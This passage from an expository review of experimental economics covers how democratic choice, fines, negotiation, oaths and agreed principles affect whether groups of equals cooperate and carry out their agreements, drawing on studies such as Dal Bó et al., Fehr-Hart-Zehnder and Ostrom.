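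The increase in selfishness is uncertain, because a test of the whole range of offers found no significant difference (p = 0.25). But there is no sign that the vote helped. A vote can show what others intend, but a dictator has no reason to care, since nobody else has a choice to make. The vote could therefore influence dictators only through obligation, which seems to have been weak or absent.

In the price-fixing experiment, people also voted without talking, yet the agreement raised the numbers they picked. Unlike in Vanberg's game, a player who expects her rivals to pick high numbers can earn more by raising her own, so a vote could change what she does without making her feel bound. Talking may also matter. *Is There a Dividend of Democracy?* (Markussen and Tyran, 2023) describes an experiment by Messer and colleagues in which voting to play a public goods game raised contributions only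 if participants could also make non-binding promises.

### The selection problem

Groups that vote for a cooperative rule may contain more cooperative people, just as cooperative people may be readier to make promises. If these groups later cooperate more than groups that had the same rule imposed on them, the vote itself may have had no effect.

*The Democracy Effect* (Dal Bó, Foster and Kamei, 2019) uses simulated experiments to show how badly researchers can be misled by comparing groups that chose a rule with groups that were assigned it. Each experiment had a hundred groups of five. Half the groups voted on a rule, and a computer decided at random which of the others got it. The more generous half of the population voted for the rule, but each member's contribution depended only on her character, so neither the rule nor the vote affected anyone's behaviour. Yet groups that had voted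 for the rule contributed more than groups that had received it at random, and the difference was statistically significant in 85% of the simulations. The bias in an actual experiment is probably smaller, because real votes are less closely tied to character.

### When a computer overrides the vote

In *Institutions and Behavior*, Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010) dealt with selection by having everyone vote and then ignoring some groups' votes at random. They put 276 students at Brown University into groups of four, whose members played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with changing partners. Two cooperators earned 50 points each, and two defectors earned 40 each. If only one player cooperated, the cooperator earned 10 and the defector 60.

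The students then voted on whether to fine lone defectors 12 points, which would cut their earnings from 60 to 48. With the fine, a player whose partner cooperated earned more by cooperating too, so the dilemma became a coordination game. Cooperating was still risky, because a player could expect to earn more from it only if she was at least 94% sure her partner would cooperate.

For each group, a computer decided at random whether to count the votes. If it counted them, the majority won, and the computer broke any tie. If it ignored them, it chose at random whether to impose the fine. Players learned whether their votes had counted and whether the fine applied, but not how many people had voted for it.

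In the first round after the vote, 72% of players cooperated in groups that had chosen the fine, compared with 50% in groups where the computer had imposed it. But 76% of players in the first set of groups had voted for the fine, compared with 52% in the second. The next table compares players who voted the same way, to remove this difference.

| Own vote | Fine chosen by vote | Fine imposed | Fine rejected by vote | No fine, by computer |
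|---|---|---|---|---|
| For the fine | 82% | 58% | 24% | 24% |
| Against the fine | 41% | 42% | 15% | 4% |

Supporters of the fine had a cooperation rate 24 percentage points higher when the group had chosen it than when the computer had imposed it (p = 0.009). Who chose the fine made no difference to opponents' cooperation in this round.

These figures also make it possible to measure how much selection matters. Cooperation was 55 points higher in groups that voted for the fine than in groups that voted against it (72% compared with 17.5%), and this gap has three parts:

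- About 4 points come from selection. Groups that adopted the fine contained more supporters, who cooperated somewhat more even without it. If these groups had played without the fine, about 22% of their members would have cooperated instead of 17.5%.
- About 35 points come from the fine. This is how much an imposed fine raised cooperation, given the mix of supporters and opponents in the groups that adopted it.
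- The remaining 15 points or so come from the fact that the group chose the fine.

(Dal Bó and colleagues put the last two at 36 and 14, but the cooperation rates they report imply 35 and 15.)

The effect on supporters did not fade quickly. After the researchers adjusted for the votes of the partners each player had met, it was between 20 and 32 points in every remaining round, though not always statistically significant. A comparison of whole groups is less conclusive. In groups with tied votes, chance alone determined whether they got the fine and whether that result came from the vote or the computer. Over the ten rounds, these groups cooperated 52% of the time with a chosen fine and 44% with an imposed one, but there were only six groups of one kind and five of the other.

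*The Democracy Effect* reaches a similar conclusion from the same data without overriding anyone's vote. The method weights supporters and opponents by their share of all voters instead of their share in the groups that adopted the fine. On the first-round figures, this lowers the estimated cooperation rate under a chosen fine from 72% to about 63%, which is still 13 points above the rate under an imposed one. The method works only if members' votes are independent, as they seem to have been here.

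The original design still leaves open the possibility that some people cooperated less because they were annoyed that the computer had just ignored their vote. That annoyance could explain part of the gap, which would then overstate the benefit of having decided.

### Information, obligation or coordination?

A group that votes for a fine also learns that at least half its members wanted it, which could make everyone more confident. Dal Bó and colleagues tested this explanation with 148 more students. The computer nearly always imposed the fine, but players also learned whether at least two or at most two members of their group had voted for it. Supporters of the fine cooperated 62.5% of the time when they learned that at least two had voted for it, and 64% when they learned that at most two had. Both rates were well below the 82% in groups that had chosen the fine. Information about the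 vote seems to explain little of the effect, at most about a fifth. However, the two sets of sessions took place almost three years apart, so other differences between them could matter.

Choosing the fine might make members feel obliged to cooperate, or it might make cooperation the obvious choice when each member needs to be confident that the others will cooperate. A second experiment in *The Democracy Effect* favours the second explanation. Participants added up two-digit numbers, and some groups voted on whether to receive a fixed sum or payment per correct answer. No one's pay depended on anyone else's work, so there was nothing to coordinate. People who had voted for payment per answer did not solve more problems than people who had it imposed by the computer. But they had also made no commitment to one another, so the result does not rule out a feeling of obligation to fellow members.

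*Democracy and Compliance in Public Goods Games* (Gallier, 2017) is a more direct challenge. Members of three-person groups voted on a rule that required each to contribute all 20 of her units, with a fine of 4 for anyone who gave less. Contributing everything cost a member 10, so she still gained 6 by contributing nothing and paying the fine. As in the Brown experiment, a computer sometimes overrode the vote. When it did, it also chose at random whether to reveal the result.

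Groups that voted for the rule contributed more than groups that voted against it, mostly because of the rule itself. Once Gallier allowed for selection and for what the vote revealed, democratic choice had no effect on average. Gallier took the rule from an earlier experiment by Jean-Robert Tyran and Lars Feld, who had found that a weak fine worked much better when groups chose it. Their comparison did not separate the effect of choosing from the effects of selection and information.

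In their review, Markussen and Tyran list more than twenty studies that found positive effects of democratic choice and over a dozen that found mixed, negative or no effects. They conclude that the effect is not a "stylized fact", meaning a regularity that researchers can take for granted. Group size may explain some of the variation. In one experiment they describe, voting raised cooperation much more in groups of two or four than in groups of ten, where people can infer less from a vote about the particular person they are about to meet. Culture may matter too. Gallier cites a study of students and workers in China who cooperated most when the rule came from outside.

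Holding a vote is also risky, because the group may vote no. Gallier reports that in an experiment by Matthias Sutter and Hannelore Weck-Hannemann, cooperation collapsed in groups that had rejected a minimum contribution.

### What the outvoted do

A majority can choose terms that exploit everyone else, and discussion sometimes helps it do so. In *Discussion and the Fairness of Majority Rule*, Woon, Ilin and colleagues (2018) had groups of five choose between an equal division and one or more divisions that favoured three members. When there was only one unequal option, discussion made individuals more willing to vote for the equal division but didn't change what groups decided. When there were five, each favouring a different set of three, the more selfish members used the chat to agree on one of them. The outvoted members then had a smaller share and had made no promise to carry out the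 decision.

Even so, people who lose a vote do respond to the result. In the price-fixing experiment, *Is Voting for a Cartel a Sign of Cooperativeness?*, those who had voted against the agreement picked 22 on average when there was no agreement and 36 when there was one. Self-interest could explain much of this increase. A player who voted no but sees the agreement take effect knows that both of the others voted yes, so she can expect high numbers from them and earn more by picking a slightly lower one.

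Some opponents picked exactly 50, as agreed, even though picking 49 never earns a player less, whatever the others do, and often earns her more. Unless they misunderstood the game, these opponents gave up possible earnings to keep an agreement they had opposed. They had also picked higher numbers in the first game than opponents who broke the agreement (21.9 compared with 18.7), so they may have been generally more cooperative.

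In the Brown experiment, opponents of the fine seem to have learned from the supporters. In the first round, they cooperated equally often whether the group had chosen the fine or the computer had imposed it. From the third to the sixth round, their cooperation rate was 27 to 35 percentage points higher if the group had chosen it, partly because they had met supporters who were cooperating more. After the sixth round, the difference was no longer significant.

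In Gallier's study, outvoted members tended to contribute less if they learned that the majority had wanted the rule but the computer, rather than the vote, had imposed it. This drop largely disappeared when the majority's vote had decided the matter. Gallier concludes that people are more willing to follow a rule they dislike if a majority has chosen it. Markussen and Tyran summarise the study as finding a negative effect of democracy on the outvoted, which is hard to reconcile with Gallier's conclusion.

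*The influence of indirect democracy and leadership choice on cooperation* supports Gallier's reading. One member of the group decided whether to adopt a policy, and the others cooperated more if the policy came from a leader they had elected. The effect was especially strong among people who had not wanted the policy. Policies chosen by a randomly appointed leader had no such effect, so the increase apparently came from the election and not from having a group member make the choice.

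Members who lose a vote may be less accommodating when the majority gives them more work. In another experiment by Sutter and Weck-Hannemann, which Gallier also cites, minimum contributions differed between members. Those with higher minimums contributed less when the group had voted for the minimums than when the same minimums came from outside. A member may feel more insulted by an unequal burden when her peers assign it than when a computer does.

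### When everyone says yes

Even when a decision requires everyone's consent, some people may be unwilling to carry it out. The forest users in Ethiopia, for example, had to agree unanimously, but few of those who agreed kept their word in full.

Unanimity hides reluctance when saying yes is easy and saying no hurts the others. A farmer who doesn't want to work may find it easier to agree and then stay at home than to block the plan. Under majority rule, an opponent can often vote no without blocking anything, so her vote is more likely to be honest, and the count gives the others some warning of how many may defect.

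Comparing what members privately want before and after a discussion helps to distinguish reluctance from a change of mind. In the version of Hopthrow and Hulbert's game with small differences in payoffs, 31% of students privately intended to cooperate beforehand, yet 8 of 10 groups decided that everyone should. About 17% of groups would have decided this if they had followed their initial majority, 59% if two advocates had been enough for a group to choose cooperation, and 89% if one had been enough. One or two members therefore seem to have led the rest to agree.

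Most of the others had apparently changed their minds, because 85% of members in groups that decided to cooperate actually cooperated when they chose in private. The remaining students, about 10 of 66, let the decision pass and then defected. Some of them may have been reluctant all along and others may have seen a chance to exploit the rest, but the group's decision looked the same in either case.

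### Feeling committed and acting on it

The voting experiments with overridden votes gave members no chance to explain their views, so they do not test whether a fair hearing makes a loss acceptable. Korsgaard, Schweiger and Sapienza came closer to testing this in an experiment with existing management teams, published in the *Academy of Management Journal*. They expected members to see a decision procedure as fairer if it took their input into account and let them influence the result. They also expected fairer procedures to make members more committed to the decision, more attached to the group and more trusting of its leader.

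The results supported these predictions. Perceived fairness accounted for only part of the effect, so the procedures must also have worked in other ways. For example, a member who influences a decision is more likely to get one she likes, and she might be committed to it for that reason alone.

The teams had leaders, so their members were not equals in the sense used here. Commitment, attachment and trust are also attitudes, which people can express without giving anything up. A manager can sincerely report that she is committed to a decision and still put her own department first when the budget is tight.

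Vanberg's experiment shows that people can endorse a rule far more often than they follow it. In the final round of voting, before participants knew whether they would be giving or receiving, 60 of 92 (65%) voted to leave the arrow where it was, which the instructions described as agreeing with the rule. When dictators then divided their own money, 28% gave as much as the rule required. To test whether a fair hearing changes what people do, an experimenter would have to let some of the losing members speak before the decision, then give everyone a private chance to profit by breaking it.

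## Does satisfaction with an agreement predict performance?

A member who resents a decision can keep to the letter of it but perform it less well, which is known as shading. If the four farmers have agreed to dig for 20 hours each, one who feels cheated can turn up for all 20 and dig slowly. Suppose an hour's work counts as one unit, as in the public goods game, and all four farmers do only 18 hours' worth of work in their 20 hours. Each then gets back 28.8 units instead of 32, so her gain falls from 12 units to 8.8, a loss of more than a quarter.

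People who are satisfied with an agreement seem likely to perform it better, but they can be satisfied with different things. A farmer may be pleased with her light workload but think it unfair to the others, or accept a heavy one as fair but dislike the neighbour who proposed it. A study that changes one of these feelings also gives stronger evidence of its effect than one that only measures it, because someone who has slacked may decide afterwards that the terms were bad.

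### The best outcome the agreement allowed

*Contracts as Reference Points* (Hart and Moore, 2008) starts from the fact that courts can enforce only part of what people promise. A judge can tell whether a wedding caterer delivered the food, but not whether she skimped on the cake. Hart and Moore assume that doing a job well takes about as much effort as doing it badly, so people do it well if they feel they got what they were due. They also assume that each side feels entitled to the best outcome the agreement allowed, and to nothing beyond it. Someone who gets less than that "shades", meaning they do the job less well, and the other side loses θ times the shortfall, where θ is between 0 and 1.

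Suppose two farmers share a repair that takes 40 hours and is worth 100 units to them together. Each hour of work leaves whoever does it 1 unit worse off, so the repair gives them a combined net gain of 60 units. They could agree now to work 20 hours each, or agree that each will work between 10 and 30 hours and settle the split on the day.

Under the open agreement, each farmer feels entitled to do only 10 hours. If they do 20 each, each falls 10 units short, for a total of 20. Any other split gives the same total, because an hour taken off one farmer goes to the other. With a θ of 0.5, shading reduces their combined payoff by 10 units, to 50.

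But sometimes one farmer falls ill and can work only 10 hours. The fixed agreement then fails and nobody repairs the channel. Under the open agreement, the other farmer works 30 hours, and neither feels unfairly treated because no other split was possible.

| Agreement | Gain if both are healthy | Gain if one is ill | Average gain, 10% chance of illness | Average gain, 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
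| 20 hours each | 60 | 0 | 54 | 48 |
| 10 to 30 hours each | 50 | 60 | 51 | 52 |

The fixed terms are better if the chance of illness is below one in seven. The farmers could do better still by agreeing on 20 hours each unless one of them is ill. Hart and Moore accept that such conditions work for events everyone can observe, such as rain at the wedding, but doubt that they work for matters of opinion. If the exception covered anyone who was "too busy", each farmer could persuade herself that it applied to her.

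Hart and Moore think much of their analysis also applies to non-binding agreements. But the analysis relies on competition to explain why terms fixed early cause less resentment than the same terms fixed late. When many buyers and sellers are looking for partners, each can see that nobody else is getting a better price. Once a buyer and seller depend on each other, they no longer have that comparison to judge the price by. Equals who have to work with their neighbours may lack such a comparison from the start.

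### A test with fixed and open prices

In 2008 Hart and Moore knew of no experiment that directly supported their assumptions. Fehr, Hart and Zehnder tested these assumptions in *Contracts as Reference Points* (2011) on 328 students in Zurich, who acted as buyers and sellers for 15 rounds with changing partners. Each buyer offered either a fixed price or a price range, and two sellers competed for the contract in an auction. The seller's cost then turned out to be either 20 (80% probability) or 80 (20% probability).

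With a fixed price, the buyer and seller could trade only if the cost was low, because competition in the auction had pushed the price down to about 40. With a range, the auction set the bottom, also at about 40, and the top was 140. The buyer chose a price within that range after both had seen the cost.

Finally, the seller chose to deliver either normal quality, worth 140 to the buyer, or low quality, worth 100. Low quality cost the seller 5 more, so neither greed nor laziness could explain why anyone chose it. The table shows the results of the main version, which 136 of the students played.

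| | Fixed price | Price range |
|---|---|---|
| Average price when the cost was low | 40.7 | 51.1 |
| Normal quality when the cost was low | 94% | 75% |
| Normal quality when the cost was high | no trade | 70% |
| Buyer's average earnings | 77.9 | 68.9 |
| Seller's average earnings | 18.1 | 27.2 |

Sellers delivered normal quality less often under the price range than under the fixed price in all five sessions, even though buyers paid them more under the range. At the lowest possible price, 35, sellers delivered normal quality an estimated 94% of the time when the price was fixed and an estimated 60% of the time when the buyer had chosen it from a range.

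A dislike of earning less than the other person cannot explain this. Shading cost a seller 5 and her buyer 40, so it narrowed the gap between their earnings by 35. By Fehr and Schmidt's formula, a seller who compared herself with her buyer should have shaded if her α was above 5/35, or about 0.14. By the estimates quoted earlier, at least 40% of people have an α above 0.5, yet sellers shaded in only 6% of fixed-price trades.

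The buyer's intentions might matter instead. A buyer who pays 40 when he could have paid 60 has chosen to be mean, while a buyer with a fixed price has no choice by then. But the fixed-price buyer chose to offer that contract, which left the seller worse off on average, and sellers rarely punished him for it.

Because buyers chose which kind of contract to offer, the comparison in the table is not fully controlled. Two further versions changed the conditions directly. In one, Fehr and colleagues lowered the top of the range from 140 to 95, which left only one possible price when the cost was high. Sellers delivered normal quality in 95% of those trades, up from 70%, even though the average price fell from 98.4 to 95. One would expect this if sellers had stopped hoping for more. This version had only two sessions.

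The other version replaced the auction with a random draw of prices from the earlier auction results. The share of normal quality under fixed prices fell from 94% to 84%. At a price of 35, the estimated advantage of a fixed price over a range shrank from 34 percentage points to 11 and was no longer statistically significant. In an earlier variant without competition, where buyers already knew the price when they chose the type of contract, the share of normal quality under fixed prices was only 67%. Fixed terms therefore seem to prevent resentment mainly when people accept how the terms were set.

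Buyers earned more with fixed prices, but buyers and sellers together earned about the same either way, 96.0 with a fixed price and 96.1 with a price range. Fixed prices reduced shading but led to more missed trades, and the two effects offset each other. A group that cares about its total earnings would have had no reason to prefer either pricing method.

The buyers in these experiments also had to pay the price in the contract. Fehr, Hart and Zehnder (2011), in *How Do Informal Agreements and Renegotiation Shape Contractual Reference Points?*, point out that earlier experiments left out informal agreements and renegotiation, which people usually rely on when they cannot go to court.

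### Does haggling lower later performance?

Negotiating might itself do harm if people resent outcomes they had hoped to improve. Hart and Schweitzer tested this in six studies in *Getting to less*. Each participant played an employee and exchanged messages with an "employer" who worked for the researchers. Some participants negotiated their wage, while others were told what it would be. Nearly everyone could end up with the same terms, usually 250 of the employer's 500 points. Participants then did a dull or mildly creative task that earned money only for the employer, and could stop whenever they liked.

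| Study | Participants | Work measured | After negotiating | After a fixed offer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 211 | Letter strings counted correctly | 24.7 | 34.2 | −28% |
| 2 | 162 | Words written | 96.4 | 132.6 | −27% |
| 3 | 259 | Sliders placed correctly | 37.9 | 44.0 | −14% |
| 4 | 190 | Letter strings counted correctly | 21.5 | 26.4 | −19% |
| 5 | 188 | Letter strings counted correctly | 23.9 | 29.6 | −19% |
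| 6 | 232 | Items moved into place | 31.0 | 40.7 | −24% |

The differences are roughly 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations. In the two online studies, the third and sixth, they are significant only after adjustment for other factors, such as the wage people had expected. Excluding negotiators who settled for less than 250 did not change the pattern. Fatigue does not seem to explain the differences either, since the people in the sixth study who did not negotiate had to write extra essays first and still did more work.

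Hart and Schweitzer chose at random who would negotiate, so the negotiation caused the drop. But their participants haggled with someone rather unpleasant. In most of the studies the employer opened at 150 and conceded slowly, and in some he began with "let's get this over with". In a supplementary study, a friendlier style of negotiating reduced the harm. Because the employers followed a script, we can learn little from the six studies about negotiations in which both sides can respond freely.

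Getting what she asked for may affect an employee's effort more than negotiating does. Kuang and Moser's *Wage Negotiation, Employee Effort, and Firm Profit* describes an experiment in which firms decided whether to let employees make a counteroffer and whether to accept it. Employees worked harder when the firm accepted and less hard when it did not. For employees on a fixed wage, the two effects cancelled out, so allowing negotiation made no difference to effort. Where firms could pay by output, they accepted fewer counteroffers and negotiation lowered effort. These results fit the idea that an offer creates an expectation. But firms were more likely to accept modest counteroffers, and employees who ask for little may also be more willing to work hard.

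### Liking the deal and trusting the other side

Hart and Schweitzer's fifth study measured several kinds of satisfaction separately. Participants agreed on a wage, which letter to count and how long the strings would be, then rated the experience on seven-point scales.

| Rating | After negotiating | After a fixed offer |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the terms | 3.28 | 3.30 |
| Satisfaction with the process | 3.31 | 2.87 |
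| Own power over the contract | 3.00 | 1.70 |
| Trust in the other participant | 2.69 | 2.95 |
| Conflict with the other participant | 4.33 | 3.79 |

The negotiators liked the process better, felt more powerful and were just as satisfied with the terms, but they did 19% less work. The difference in trust was small enough to be due to chance.

How people felt about the other person also predicted their work better than how they felt about the deal. When Hart and Schweitzer analyzed all the ratings except perceived conflict together, satisfaction with the terms and with the process had no detectable link to the amount of work, while each extra point of trust was associated with 4.7 more correct strings. When they added perceived conflict, each point of it was associated with 5.7 fewer strings, and the link with trust almost disappeared.

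There are two reasons to treat this with caution. First, answers to the satisfaction questions were not very consistent with one another, so the scales may have been too crude to detect a real link. Second, participants answered all the questions after they had finished working. The conflict scale includes a question about whether helping the other person was important to them, which is close to asking how hard they had tried, and someone who had stopped early might well say no.

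The employee's expectations had a less consistent effect. In the second study, employees who expected 100 more points wrote about 19 fewer words, and in the sixth, those who expected more also did less work. In the fourth and fifth, expectations made no significant difference to how much employees got right.

### Talk, trust and mood after the deal

In *After the deal*, Mislin, Campagna and Bottom (2011) studied what makes an employee carry out a contract well when nobody can monitor her. Mislin details the first experiment in *Negotiations*, a lecture given while the research was still in progress. The experiment paired 256 students as employer and employee. The employer offered a fixed wage, a bonus if a project succeeded, or both. The employee then spent nothing, $5.00 or $8.50 of her own money on the project, which gave it a 0%, 50% or 80% chance of success.

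Spending $8.50 instead of $5.00 costs $3.50 more and raises the chance of a bonus by 30 percentage points, so a selfish employee gains from it only if the bonus is at least $11.67 (3.50/0.3). Bonuses above that level led employees to spend more, but did not fully explain how much they spent.

The researchers also showed some employers a cheerful film clip before they made their offer, which changed neither the offer nor what employees spent. They let some pairs chat for ten minutes. Employers who had chatted offered higher wages (an average of $7.68 instead of $5.56) and higher bonuses ($12.48 instead of $10.60). But the chat had no direct effect on what employees spent.

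Employees who saw their employer as kind and honest spent more. Each point on that scale raised the odds of choosing a higher level by about 6%, compared with about 24% for each extra dollar of bonus. An employee's good mood after the deal had a similarly small and less certain effect. In a second analysis in the lecture, with 114 employees instead of 128, neither link was significant. The published paper concludes that trust built through talk helped employees carry out the contract. The researchers assigned talk at random, but not trust, so the link between trust and carrying out the contract is a correlation.

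Their second experiment did change the employee's mood, using a film, and the result depended on how the employer paid. The estimates in the lecture imply that a bonus raised average spending from $3.27 to $4.18 among employees in a neutral mood. Cheerful employees spent almost the same amount on average under fixed pay ($3.68) as with a bonus ($3.62). These figures are imprecise because there were only 61 observations, and they concern general cheerfulness rather than satisfaction with an agreement. Small talk before the deal made employees more willing to take a financial risk on the employer later.

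A strained negotiation can even improve performance. Across five studies, Campagna, Mislin and Bottom's *Motivated by guilt and low felt trust* found that negotiators who had used anger as a tactic felt guilty and less trusted afterwards. Those feelings led them to cooperate more in carrying out the deal, even to their own disadvantage. The angry negotiator may be making amends while the person he shouted at is shading on the deal, so asking only one of them about the relationship could give a misleading forecast.

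### When both sides think they gave more

Two people can accept the same agreement and each believe that they made the larger sacrifice. Psychologists call a judgment self-serving when it unintentionally favors the person making it. People tend to overestimate their share of joint work. If each of the four farmers thinks she did 30% of the digging, their claims add up to 120%. Suppose they divide a benefit of 100 units equally and each feels entitled to 30. Each then feels she got 5 units too few, and with a θ of 0.5 the group loses 10 units to shading. Giving one farmer the 30 she expects would leave 70 for the other three, who expect 90 in total.

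Charness and Haruvy (1999), in *Self-Serving Biases*, compared what employers and employees considered a reasonable response to the same wage. A random draw or the experimenter set the wage for each of 39 employees, who then chose an effort level between 0.1 and 1.0. More effort cost the employee money and earned the employer more. Before seeing the employee's choice, each of 39 employers wrote down the effort level he would have chosen in the employee's place.

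Employers said they would have chosen an average effort of 0.381, while employees actually chose 0.329. The employer's figure was higher in 188 cases, equal in 90 and lower in 102. Chance decided who was an employer, so the two groups should have started with similar values. But the employers were describing effort they would never have to pay for, and people are often more generous when a choice is hypothetical. Charness and Haruvy acknowledge that they cannot separate this from the effect of the role. An experiment they cite by Linda Babcock and colleagues gives better evidence that roles matter. Arbitrarily making someone the plaintiff or the defendant strongly affected what they thought was fair.

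An employer's satisfaction with his employee depended on the money he received and on how her effort compared with what he said he would have done in her place. Performance affected satisfaction here, so when people deal with one another repeatedly, the two may be linked because good work makes partners satisfied, even if satisfaction does not improve their work.

### From employers and workers to equals

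Nearly all of this evidence concerns two parties, one of whom pays while the other delivers. The finding most likely to hold among equals is that people make self-serving judgments, because this does not depend on those roles. Reuben and Riedl's groups had no employer, yet high-benefit and low-benefit members each seemed to punish by the rule that suited them better.

The idea that open terms invite resentment should also apply in part to groups of equals. Farmers who agree to "do what they can" leave as much room for disappointment as a buyer and seller who leave the price open. Fixed terms may protect farmers less than they protected buyers in Zurich, though, because the farmers' terms don't come from an auction. A fair hearing or a vote might make the terms acceptable in the same way, but Fehr and colleagues tested only competition.

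Shading also works differently in a group. A resentful seller in Zurich hurt only the buyer who had disappointed her. In the ordinary public goods game, a farmer who withholds 5 units of work leaves each of the other three 2 units worse off, including those who took her side, which may deter her. But she saves 5 units and loses only 2, whereas the seller had to pay to shade. Both resentment and self-interest therefore give the farmer a reason to shade, and she can easily excuse slow work.

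Hart and Schweitzer's result is the least likely to apply to a group of equals, because they compared haggling with a fixed offer from someone entitled to make it, and no member of such a group is entitled to do that. The members have to talk, and discussing a shared dilemma usually raises cooperation a great deal. The difference may be that people who discuss a dilemma are looking for a plan that benefits everyone, while each point an employee won in Hart and Schweitzer's wage talks came out of the employer's budget. If so, the farmers risk more by bargaining over who owes the most hours than by discussing how to get the channel repaired.

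## What helps a group of equals carry out its decision?

A remedy can help only if it addresses the reason a group fails. Fines make breaking an agreement less profitable, but they don't help farmers who disagree about what they promised. A clearer plan helps those farmers, but it doesn't deter someone who understands it and would rather stay at home. A group can change what its members say, sign or can do to one another without lowering its original goal.

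### Talk and fines

*Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) tested talk and fines separately and together. Groups of eight shared a resource that, like a fishing ground, pays less when people overuse it. In each round, every player divided 10 or 25 tokens between this resource and a safe investment. *Common-Pool Resources and Institutions* (Ostrom, 2002) reports that the group gains most when its members put a total of 36 tokens into the resource, or 4.5 each. In equilibrium, they put in 8 each and get only 39% of the possible gain.

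These figures imply that a player who puts in *x* tokens when the group puts in *X* gains an amount proportional to *x*(72 − *X*). If everyone puts in 4.5, each gains 4.5 × 36 = 162. A player who breaks this agreement can gain 10 × 30.5 = 305 if she has 10 tokens, and 20 × 20.5 = 410 if she has 25. The temptation to break it is therefore stronger when players have more tokens.

When players had 10 tokens, groups that met face to face before every round got 99% of the possible gain, compared with 34% for groups that could not talk. The next table shows the results with 25 tokens. In some of these groups, a player could pay 5 to 20 cents to fine another player 10 to 80 cents. The last row comes from Ostrom (1998), *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons*.

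| What the group could do | Share of possible gain | After fees and fines | Choices that broke the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither talk nor fine | 21% | 21% | – |
| Talk once | 55% | 55% | 25% |
| Talk before every round | 73% | 73% | 13% |
| Fine, but not talk | 37% | 9% | – |
| Talk once, then fine | 85% | 67% | – |
| Talk, then adopt its own fines | 93% | 90% | 4% |
| Talk, but adopt no fines | 56% | 56% | 42% |

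Talking helps a group carry out a plan as well as find one. In a 1995 experiment that Ostrom describes, Moir simply told groups what the best plan was, and this changed their choices for only one round. Groups that met repeatedly could also scold members who broke the agreement, even without knowing who they were. One player complained that "some scumbucket is investing more than we agreed upon", and after such complaints the rule-breakers tended to return to the agreed amount. Meetings take time, but even groups that had to pay for permission to talk got about 80% of the possible gain. Talk was less reliable when the temptation to break the agreement was strong and the group met only once.

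When players could fine each other but not talk, they lost most of what the fines gained. They used fines too often, and some who had been fined took revenge on people who had invested little, suspecting them of having imposed the fine. Groups did better when they talked first, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of talking, because players who could impose fines also saw what each person had invested, while players who could only talk saw just the total. Ostrom's 1998 and 2002 accounts differ on whether one conversation followed by fines works better than talking before every round. After costs, the figures are 67% and 73% respectively in the 2002 account, but 69% and 62% in the 1998 account.

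Groups that designed their own fines, which ranged from 10 cents to a dollar, did best. But only six groups of experienced players had this option, and four took it. As with voting, more cooperative groups may have been more willing to adopt fines. *Synergistic effects of voting and enforcement on internalized motivation to cooperate* (DeCaro, Janssen and Lee, 2015) compared rules that groups voted on with rules that the experimenters imposed. In its 40 groups, voting and enforcement reinforced each other.

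Results from later experiments differ on whether a group that can talk also needs to punish. Cason and Gangadharan (2016), in *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance*, found that punishment did not raise cooperation, whether or not people could talk, and that talk alone worked well. Koch and colleagues found that unequal groups did best with both talk and punishment, provided they talked first.

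The largest test suggests that the effect of punishment depends heavily on the situation. Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, had 7,100 people play under 360 sets of conditions, in groups of 2 to 20. They scored each group's earnings from 0, if nobody contributed, to 1, if everyone contributed everything. In a second wave, run to check the first, punishment raised contributions from 74% to 82% of what players had. But the average earnings score fell from 0.72 to 0.68 (p = 0.056), and the effect ranged across conditions from a 44% loss to a 29% gain. The best predictor of this effect was whether players could talk, although its influence also depended on other features, such as the number of rounds.

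A group can avoid personal revenge by setting a fixed penalty that no member has to impose personally. In an experiment by Markussen, Putterman and Tyran (*Self-Organization for Collective Action*), most groups voted for a formal penalty when it was large enough to deter free-riding and cost only 10% of what cooperation could gain them. Someone must still find out who defected, which the farmers cannot do if they see only a total.

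### Swearing to tell the truth

Members who would cooperate but doubt one another may need a reason to believe what the others say. In *Coordination with Communication under Oath*, Jacquemet, Luchini and colleagues (2015) tested whether an oath could provide one. In their game, a receiver could take a safe €9.75, which left the sender with €3, or rely on the sender. If the receiver relied on the sender and the sender cooperated, the receiver earned €10 and the sender €5. If the sender did not cooperate, the receiver earned €3 and the sender €4.75.

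The sender earned slightly more by cooperating, but the receiver had to be 96% sure that the sender would cooperate before giving up the safe option was worthwhile. Participants played ten rounds with changing partners. In the sessions with communication, the sender first announced a choice or sent a message that left it open. In some sessions, the researchers invited each participant to sign a "solemn oath" to tell the truth throughout the experiment. Signing was voluntary, and 54 of the 60 participants in the main oath sessions signed.

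| | Messages, no oath | Messages and oath | No messages, no oath | Oath, no messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receiver relied on the sender | 59% | 77% | 49% | 43% |
| Sender cooperated | 80% | 93% | 81% | 84% |
| Both | 53% | 75% | 41% | 36% |

The oath helped only when senders could say something, so it did not simply make people more cooperative. Receivers who relied on the sender met a cooperative one 89% of the time without the oath and 97% with it. They therefore earned about €9.21 on average without the oath, which was less than the safe amount, and €9.79 with it, which was slightly more.

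Changing "I will choose" to "I promise to choose" did not have the same effect. With promises, both players made the cooperative choice only 34% of the time, though the researchers ran just two such sessions. They suggest that a false promise may do more damage than a false announcement.

An oath is easy to arrange, but nobody in this experiment had to give up money to keep it, because senders earned more by cooperating. Jacquemet and colleagues leave open what an oath would do when people earn more by lying. It might have less effect in the ordinary public goods game, because a farmer who has sworn only to tell the truth can keep her oath by announcing that she will stay at home.

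### Agreeing on a principle

Even members who trust one another can fail when circumstances change. Suppose the farmers agree that each will repair her own stretch of the channel, and then a landslide buries one stretch completely. The farmer responsible for that stretch cannot do what the rule requires. If they had instead agreed on a principle such as "do whatever brings the most water, and share the work equally", they would still know what to do.

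*Building an Equilibrium* (Gibbons, Grieder and colleagues, 2021) compared broad principles with narrow rules in a trading game. Each buyer was paired with the same seller throughout, and both knew that the game would change after a few periods, but not how. Before trading, they could discuss and write down a non-binding agreement. Shortly before the change, the researchers described several things that might happen and asked both partners, for each one, what their agreement required and what they expected the two of them to do.

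Pairs who had written down a principle earned more after the change than pairs who had written only a rule. They were more willing to do what they thought their agreement required, and their choices more often matched what their partners expected, though they were no more likely to agree on what it required.

Since these pairs had chosen their own principles, they may already have been better partners. The researchers therefore prompted other pairs to adopt principles. More pairs then did so, and more of them settled on the efficient quality immediately after the change. But some buyers paid less than their sellers expected. This led to conflict, and the pairs' long-run earnings did not improve.

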